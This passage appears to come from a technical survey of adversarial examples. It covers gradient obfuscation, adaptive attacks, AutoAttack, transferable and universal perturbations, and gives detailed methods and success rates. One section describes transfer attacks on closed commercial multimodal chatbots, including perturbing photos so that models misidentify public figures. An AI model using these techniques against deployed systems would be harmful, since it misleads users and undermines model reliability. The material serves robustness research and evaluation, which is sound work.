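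Obfuscation took three forms. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no usable slope. *Stochastic gradients* vary from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, which shrink or inflate the gradient until it is useless.

Thermometer encoding shatters gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a method they named *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

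For random defences they used expectation over transformation, this time averaging the gradient over many draws of the defence's random numbers. One defence randomly rescaled and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack over more random patterns as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient reduced its accuracy to zero.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
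|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training gave lower accuracy than adversarial training alone. At the same budget, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which does not use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy. The encoded network had trained against a weaker attack and did not learn to resist the stronger one. Another defence, which randomly switches off neurons, fell to 0%. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step, which is unreliable when each random draw gives a different gradient.

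The one partial success was against Defense-GAN, where the new attack worked on 45% of MNIST images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) slightly overstates the result by reporting that all seven defences were broken. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below the published claims.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients: single-step attacks work better than iterative ones, black-box attacks work better than white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget fail to reach 100% success, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, and a larger budget does not raise the success rate. None of these can happen if the attacker is searching well. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker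 can, and an unlimited budget lets the attacker replace the image altogether. Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning against an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since any attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

Researchers began to treat the list of five signs of gradient obfuscation as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list cannot be used this way for defences that inject random noise, because the signs do not cover every case. The original list also came with a warning that it was incomplete.

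### Adaptive attacks

The pattern persisted after 2018 because a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence, which has to withstand every attack within the perturbation budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore asked that every proposal include an adaptive attack, built only after the defence is fully specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences. The original evaluations had overestimated these defences despite attempting adaptive attacks. Some of the successful strategies worked on several defences, but none would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. The October 2025 study *The Attacker Moves Second* found a similar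 pattern in defences for language models.

Researchers choose which defences to attack, so these counts are not random samples of all defences, but they show that designers' own tests were a poor guide to robustness. Adversarial training has held up under repeated testing, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists its drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, it lowers clean accuracy, and robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others.

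### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove manual tuning from the basic robustness test. They attributed many wrong results to how people ran PGD. PGD needs a manually chosen step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Adding steps does not fix this, because the loss usually levels off after a few. The cross-entropy loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 does not change the predicted label, but it can make the gradient vanish, as happened with defensive distillation.

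Their version, *Auto-PGD*, adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled since the last check, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move and is important in attacks on unknown models.

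The *difference of logits ratio* was proposed to solve the scale problem. It is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with the sign reversed. With logits of 9, 4 and 1 and a correct top answer, this gives −(9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = −0.625. Logits of 900, 400 and 100 give the same value, so scaling up the logits no longer hides the gradient.

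AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the logit ratio, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes random square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

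An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the best single attack. If two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images, but only 30 of those images are the same, the best single attack leaves 50% accuracy and the combination leaves 30%.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The remaining network differed from its reported figure by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a test with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Accuracy was also lower than reported for all nine randomised models they tested.

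The results of the individual attacks show why the suite needs variety. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the logit-ratio version left 0.00%. On another, FAB fooled no additional images, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Square Attack uses no gradients, and a gradient-free attack doing better than white-box attacks is one of the five signs of hidden gradients.

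Genuinely robust networks lost much less. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and from 46.06% to 43.21% for one that Wong and colleagues had trained with random-start FGSM. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack left Mądry and colleagues' network with 88.56% accuracy, slightly below the 90.57% under the gradient attacks. Their conjecture about PGD therefore held fairly well for their own networks, though gradient attacks were not quite the strongest even there.

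Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It uses the same settings for every network, so it is not an adaptive attack, and its accuracy figures are upper limits on a network's true robustness. An attack designed for a particular defence may still succeed where AutoAttack fails.

### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its entry rules are meant to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one of the stronger networks from 2019 has 59.53% accuracy. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a third-party copy of the scores fetched on 20 April 2026, lists only three networks, one from 2021 with 66.11% and two from 2023 with 70.69% and 71.07%, so newer and better ones may exist.

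The top network's designers added 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, according to *Initial Query*, a language-model prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website that contains an older copy of the leaderboard. The network classifies 93.27% of clean images correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still defeat it on more than a fifth of all images. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the score covers one kind of perturbation at one size.

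### A gradient-disrupting defence in 2026

Researchers still propose defences that work by disturbing gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by having the network sample a label and rewarding it if the label was correct. Half the time, the training procedure picked a label at random instead. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for an ordinary network, while clean accuracy was only about two points lower.

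The network's advantage mostly disappeared when Zou and colleagues tested it with other attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it with 16.71% accuracy, against 15.42% for the ordinary network, and Square Attack left the two with 11.96% and 11.6%. Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network reduced the trial-and-error network's accuracy to 8.29%, while those computed on another network trained the same way left it at 48.84%. Black-box attacks therefore did much better than white-box PGD, as they had against the defences of 2018. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

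They explain the effect by measuring the gradients during an attack. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). On the new network, they often pointed in opposing directions (about −0.2) and were about a sixth as long, so PGD kept changing direction. They write in their abstract that gradient attacks fail "within practical iteration budgets". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had rejected this kind of limit in 2018, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

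The PGD test also looks weak. Its L2 budget was 7.0, about 20 times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to force a chosen label on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A well-tuned attack with that budget should have reduced accuracy to almost zero, but the ordinary network in the PGD test still had 5% accuracy after 250 steps.

The method worked better when combined with adversarial training. The combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 32.41% under Square Attack, compared with 24.87% and 19.55% for a network that had only adversarial training. Since Square Attack uses no gradients, some of this gain is probably real. But the comparison network was weak. Zou and colleagues had trained it on FGSM examples with a small budget of 3/255, and under their PGD test it did no better than a network without adversarial training. PGD examples computed on the combined network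 itself left it with 46.91% accuracy, while examples transferred from the comparison network left it with 22.56%, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

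## Attacks that transfer from one model to another

The iterative attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they attack. An attacker without access to those gradients can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, but the example has to be transferable, meaning that it also fools models not used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that many examples transfer, even between networks with different architectures or training images.

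Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, call this cross-model transfer and distinguish it from cross-instance transfer, their name for universality. For example, a perturbation computed for one photograph of a stop sign is transferable if it fools five different classifiers, though it may do nothing when added to a photograph of a lorry. A perturbation that makes one classifier err on most photographs but doesn't affect other classifiers is universal but not transferable.

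### Why extra steps can reduce transfer

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on Inception v3 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of them, and ten-step iterative FGSM fooled it on 100%. On a different network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded more often than the iterative attack, at 28.2% against 22.8%. The iterative attack's success on the other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

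One explanation for why iterative attacks transfer less well than FGSM is overfitting. Networks that do the same task have similar loss surfaces, but each surface also has small irregularities of its own. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow these irregularities to a peak that other networks don't have. FGSM can't follow them because it uses only the gradient at the starting point.

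Dong and colleagues compare crafting the perturbation to training a model. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unknown models to the test data. Methods that help a trained model generalise to new data should therefore help a perturbation generalise to new models. Most later work on transfer follows this idea.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum to iterative FGSM. The attack keeps a running sum g of past gradients and moves in the direction of that sum:

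$$g^{k+1}=\mu\,g^{k}+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g^{k+1})\big)$$

The sum starts at zero, and the factor μ sets how much of it is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is plain iterative FGSM. With μ = 1, which transferred best, all past gradients have equal weight. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, keeps an unusually large gradient from dominating the sum.

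Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is +3, +2, −1 and +2 over four steps (in arbitrary units), and each step moves the value by 1.6 colour levels out of 255. Plain iterative FGSM moves the value up, up, down and up, for a net change of 3.2 levels. With momentum and μ = 1, each step follows the running sum of the gradients, which is 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the value moves up every time and changes by 6.4 levels. The one negative gradient may have come from a quirk of the surrogate, and the running sum stops it from reversing the third step.

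In the same experiment, momentum raised success on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. Dong and colleagues found that successive moves pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also mention another possible explanation for the better transfer. Steadier moves produce a larger L2 change within the same L∞ budget, as in the example above, and larger changes may simply transfer better.

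### Several surrogates and transformed images

An attacker can also compute the perturbation on several surrogates at once, so that it does not depend on the irregularities of any one model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced these ensemble attacks and used them to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose workings were unknown to the attackers.

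Dong and colleagues measured the gain with four networks. Momentum examples computed on one network fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, depending on the network. Examples computed on the other three together fooled it 87.9% of the time when the attack averaged their logits, compared with 83.3% when it averaged their probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged their losses. Networks hardened by ensemble adversarial training, the defence that Tramèr and colleagues had proposed, were more resistant, but examples computed on six other networks still fooled one of them 40.3% of the time.

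Varying the image instead of the model takes less computation. The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes the image and pads it back to full size before each gradient computation. The surrogate then processes each feature at a slightly different place and scale, much as a different network might. In the general formula for attacks, the average over transformations t partly substitutes for the average over models f. Athalye and colleagues had earlier used the same average to keep an attack working from new viewpoints.

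The translation-invariant attack closely approximates the average gradient over shifted copies of an image by computing one gradient and blurring it, which is faster than computing a gradient for every copy. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines this with random resizing and an ensemble of four ordinary networks. The resulting examples, computed without any knowledge of the defences, fooled eight defended systems 82% of the time on average.

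### Flat regions of the loss

Some attacks look for a perturbation whose neighbours also have a high loss. A one-dimensional example shows why this might help an attack transfer. On the surrogate, the loss is 10 at a change of 3, 1 at 2.5 and 3.5, and 7 everywhere between −4 and −2. On the attacked model, the loss curve is the same but shifted 0.5 to the right. A change of 3 then gives a loss of only 1, while a change of −3 still gives 7.

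A common way to find such regions is to compute gradients at several random points near the current image and move along their average. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that purely random points often lead to regions that are flat but not very high. In their version, the direction to each new point comes from the gradient at the previous one, and only the distance is random. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised average success on eight other networks from 63.7% to 79.9%.

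The better transfer requires more computation, because an attack with ten steps and 20 sampled points at each computes 200 gradients per image instead of ten. Plots show that the loss around the finished adversarial examples is flatter and higher, but the sampling changes other things as well, so flatness may not fully explain the improvement.

### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers usually test new transfer methods under their own settings, so the published figures are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore ran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps for untargeted attacks, and ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. They tested the resulting images on five defended systems and seven other ordinary networks. Three of these networks are convolutional, like ResNet-50, and four are vision transformers, which process an image as a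 sequence of patches.

Their own averages include the surrogate, which flatters attacks that overfit it. The averages in the table below leave it out.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven other ordinary networks | Five defended systems | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
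| Momentum with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| MEF, which searches for flat regions | 99.3% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

FGSM did better than its iterative version on all twelve systems. The table also shows that success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer, since five of these attacks fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but their results on other models ranged from 22% to 90%. Momentum alone gives a modest gain. MEF has the highest average among the methods that only change how the attack uses gradients, and OPS has the highest average overall.

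Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that alter the surrogate, including DRA, which fine-tunes it beforehand so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely. DRA averaged 82.3% on the five defended systems, slightly more than OPS. An attack that used a diffusion model to make its changes less noticeable transferred much less well.

Attacking four convolutional networks at once, with momentum, raised average success on the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. MEF reached 81.6% on the same transformers using ResNet-50 alone, so a better search on one surrogate can raise success more than adding three surrogates. An attack can also combine the two approaches.

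The defended systems are harder to fool than the success rates in their column imply, because those rates count every wrong label, including those on images that a system would have got wrong without an attack. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under even the weakest attacks, which is probably close to its ordinary error rate. Its error rate rose to only 47.6% under MEF, 60.9% under OPS and 70.8% under DRA. MEF had a much higher success rate, 86.7%, against a system that removes noise from images before classifying them.

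Many newer methods did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, combines momentum with a correction based on gradients at nearby points, and it averaged 52.7%, with the surrogate included. Of the 21 gradient-based methods that the benchmark lists after it, ten scored lower, including GI-FGSM from 2024, which averaged 44.7%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. They found that many studies left out strong existing methods of the same type, and that some studies of image transformations compared their results only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker. Part of VMI-FGSM's lead may come from its extra gradient computations, and they ask future studies to report how much computation their attacks use.

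They also point out that many studies still test adversarial examples with unrounded pixel values, and recommend saving them as image files first.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity. If networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, a step along the overall slope should work on all of them. This fits the finding that FGSM transfers better than its iterative version. It doesn't explain why the best iterative attacks, which follow paths where the slope keeps changing, transfer far better than FGSM.

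Dong and colleagues give the more general explanation that models learn similar decision boundaries (the surfaces that separate one class from another) around a given image. This is plausible, but it mostly restates the observation that attacks transfer, because it does not explain why networks with different architectures would learn similar boundaries.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for this transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain many faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. Two networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

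The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns typical of real classes. Each training image was perturbed slightly until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, and the image was then stored with that label. For instance, a photograph that people still saw as a dog was labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns typical of real cats. Architectures that learned more from this training set were also easier to fool with transferred examples.

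Preetum Nakkiran objected in the same year that some adversarial examples are ordinary errors of a single network. He constructed examples that fooled one network but hardly transferred to others, and a new network trained on them with their wrong labels learned almost nothing useful. His objection does not refute the main experiment, but it means that shared patterns cannot explain every adversarial example. The benchmark results fit a mixture of both kinds, since plain iterative FGSM succeeds almost every time on its surrogate and mostly fails on other models.

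Transfer depends on architecture as well as data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with a momentum attack fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 57.9% of the time but a standard vision transformer only 14.5% of the time, although both models classify photographs into the same 1,000 classes. If shared patterns cause transfer, networks with different architectures must learn different parts of them.

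### Why targeted attacks transfer less

On an ImageNet classifier, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers, whereas a targeted attack has to make both models predict the same target class. If the surrogate classifies an altered stop sign as "speed limit 80" and the attacked model classifies it as "speed limit 60", the attack has transferred as an untargeted attack but failed as a targeted one.

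Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted examples made with existing methods almost never kept their chosen label on another model. Their ensemble attacks, which compute each example on several models at once, were the first to transfer a large share of targeted examples. Targeted examples computed on a single model still transfer poorly. When Niu and colleagues used a momentum attack on ResNet-50, that network assigned the chosen label to 98.1% of the images, but each of eight other networks did so for at most 0.2%. Their own method reached 28.6% on the network most similar to ResNet-50 and less than 9% on the others.

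Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better. However, the highest average in their results, 56.6%, came from L2T, an untargeted method they adapted for comparison. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step. It made the seven other ordinary networks assign the attacker's chosen label to between 41.5% and 93.6% of images, but the adversarially trained network did so for only 0.2%. OPS was the exception, with 45.2% on that network. The targeted rate measures the defence more cleanly than the untargeted rate, because mistakes a network would have made anyway rarely match the attacker's chosen label.

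### Closed commercial models

Researchers now mostly attack commercial chatbots that accept images, whose owners keep the weights and architectures secret. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker chooses a target image instead of a target label. The attacker then uses public vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The perturbation is adjusted until these encoders give the altered photograph nearly the same numbers as the target image. Many chatbots are built on such encoders, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. This may be why the attacks transfer, though nobody outside the companies can check how similar their encoders are to the public ones.

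Untargeted attacks computed on ordinary classifiers work only moderately well. Niu and colleagues computed adversarial examples on three classifiers and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to classify them. Accuracy was 79.2% on clean images, 74.7% under the momentum attack and 47.5% under their own attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes weak direct transfer to how much commercial models differ from public surrogates. It adds surrogate ensembles and varied inputs to improve transfer.

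Encoder-based attacks can also succeed with old methods. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models, with a budget of 8/255. It perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, and asked four commercial or openly released models who the person was in the resulting 90 images.

| Model | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
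|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The right-hand column may include people a model would not have recognised in the clean photograph either. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not in the test, because both refuse to identify people in images.

Specialised methods achieve higher targeted success rates. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses five public surrogates, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. It matches the overall description of the target image and the descriptions of its parts. During the computation, it varies the image's brightness and colour balance and shifts weight between the surrogates according to how the match on each is changing.

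Each model was tested on 1,000 pairs of images. The model described the altered photograph and the target image, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success. On six commercial models the average success rate was 75.0%, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. The best earlier method averaged 58.9%. Sharing a subject with the target is easier than matching one label out of 1,000, so these rates are not comparable with those for classifiers. Accidental matches don't seem to inflate these rates, though, because the weakest method in the comparison scored 0.1%.

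In August 2026 Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models. The average fell to 66.7%, including 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The three GPT-5.6 models were harder to fool than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results for Anthropic's models also vary between versions. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) improved on earlier methods more against Anthropic's models than against OpenAI's or Google's.

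Simple image filters reduce the success of these attacks without stopping them. On 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues measured an average success rate of 85.5% with no filter, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The strongest defence they tried, a learned method for cleaning images, lowered the rate to 58.7%. They had not designed the attack around any of these filters, so an attacker who did could probably succeed more often.

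## Universal perturbations: one change for many inputs

The transfer attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker can add to any image, including images taken after the attacker computed it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that large image networks are vulnerable to such changes.

Their definition has two conditions. Write k(x) for the label that the model predicts for input x, and μ for a distribution of inputs, such as photographs of the kind in ImageNet. A perturbation δ is universal for a budget ε and a share ρ if

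$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

The second condition means that δ changes the label on at least a fraction ρ of inputs drawn from μ. The *fooling rate* is the fraction of inputs whose label changes. A universal perturbation doesn't have to work on every input, so a claim of universality means little without a fooling rate and an input distribution.

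### The 2016 algorithm

The attacker collects a sample of images, sets δ to zero and takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current δ to the image. If this already changes the label, go to the next image.
2. If not, find the smallest extra change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool for this, an iterative method that treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the closest one.
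3. Add the extra change to δ, then project δ back to the budget.

After each pass through the sample, the attacker measures the fooling rate on it and stops once the rate reaches ρ.

For example, suppose an input has two values and the L2 budget is 1.5. Image A changes label once the first value rises by 1, and image B once the second rises by 1. The algorithm sets δ to (1, 0) for image A and then to (1, 1) for image B. The length of (1, 1) is 1.41, which is within the budget, so one pass is enough. With a budget of 1.2, projection shrinks (1, 1) to (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither image, although (1, 0) would have fooled image A. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) points out that the algorithm may never reach its target.

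The order of the images also affects the result. For the network GoogLeNet, five different orders gave five perturbations that looked alike in style but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of at most 0.1.

### Fooling rates, sample size and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and tested them on 50,000 other images. They used an L∞ budget of 10/255.

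| Network used to compute δ | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

The rates on the 10,000 sample images were almost the same as on the unseen ones, so the perturbations had not overfitted the sample. Even with a sample of 500 images, fewer than one per class, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was above 30%.

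Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called these perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks. Transfer between networks was uneven, though. Perturbations computed on VGG-F and CaffeNet, the easiest networks to fool directly, worked well only on each other. All six networks tested were convolutional, so these results don't show whether the perturbations would fool a vision transformer.

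On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 (on the 0 to 255 scale) changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. That length is about 4% of the average for ImageNet images, which is about 50,000. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a 4% distortion is often slightly visible, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

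Most images in a class also tended to move to the same wrong label, and images from many classes moved to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Running DeepFool on one image after another is slow, so Shafahi and colleagues maximised the average loss over the sample directly. Their method is PGD with one perturbation shared by all the images, so each step follows the average gradient over a small batch.

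Ordinary cross-entropy loss causes a problem here because it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss on one of ten images to 50 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, while another raises all ten to 4. The first has the higher average, 5.09 against 4, but fools the model on only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss on each image. With a cap of 9, the first perturbation averages 0.99, so the attacker correctly chooses the second.

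They compared the two methods on ImageNet, with 5,000 sample images, ten passes and a budget of 10/255.

| | Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the 2016 algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under gradient ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the 2016 algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time for gradient ascent | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

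Gradient ascent is clearly faster than the 2016 algorithm, but its gain in strength is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In the original experiments, the 2016 algorithm changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels and left 21.1% unchanged. Accuracy could therefore have been at most slightly above 21.1%, close to the 19.8% under gradient ascent.

Later gradient methods are also stronger. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) builds on the same average-loss objective. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) reports that the 2023 method has a fooling rate of 94.0% on ResNet-152, ten points above the 2016 algorithm at the same perturbation budget.

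### Generators

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbation. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) fed a fixed random pattern into the generator, scaled its output to the perturbation budget and added the result to training images. They adjusted the generator's weights to make the attacked classifier make mistakes. On VGG-19, the method reached a fooling rate of 80.1%, compared with 77.8% for the 2016 algorithm.

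The method also produced targeted universal perturbations. With a budget of 10/255, a single pattern made Inception v3 label 74.1% of test images as "soccer ball". The average success rate over ten randomly chosen target classes was 52.0%. The patterns resembled their target classes.

Other generators produce many perturbations instead of one, such as *NAG* (2017), which models the distribution of universal perturbations for a classifier so that an attacker can draw new ones. This variety makes simple defences less useful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images with ten precomputed universal perturbations, but a new perturbation still fooled the retrained network 76.2% of the time. Repeating the procedure did not help.

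### Attacks without any images

Researchers have also found universal perturbations without using sample images. The method in *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses only the network's internal layers. It searches for the δ that produces the strongest activations (the outputs of a layer's units) at every convolutional layer. These activations then disrupt the ones a real image would produce. The method changed 47.1% of VGG-16's labels, far fewer than methods that use images.

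Lee and colleagues narrowed the gap by using the perturbation itself as a source of images. They noticed that a network may label a whole universal perturbation "safe" but label cropped parts of it "brain coral" or "puck". Their method adds random noise to the current δ, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and attacks them as if they were photographs. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles these crops and gives more weight to the ones that δ affects least.

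The resulting perturbation, computed on ResNet-152, had a fooling rate of 85.7% on that network and an average of 77.7% on four others. The gradient-aggregation method, which used real ImageNet images, reached 94.0% and 69.1%. The method without images thus transferred better from ResNet-152, but slightly worse from GoogLeNet. Lee and colleagues chose their settings using ImageNet training images, so their procedure was not entirely free of data.

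### Why one direction works on so many images

If the decision boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be no better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need an L2 length of about 20,000 to fool most ImageNet images, ten times the length of their universal perturbations, so the orientations must be related.

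They first proposed that the network's decision boundaries near different images face in similar directions. The smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so they computed this change for many images and found the results lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random perturbation built from the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise not restricted to those directions.

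In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found this explanation incomplete. If the boundaries are flat, the theory predicts larger universal perturbations as the number of shared directions grows, and deep networks have too many shared directions for it to explain such small perturbations. They argued that the curvature of the boundaries matters more.

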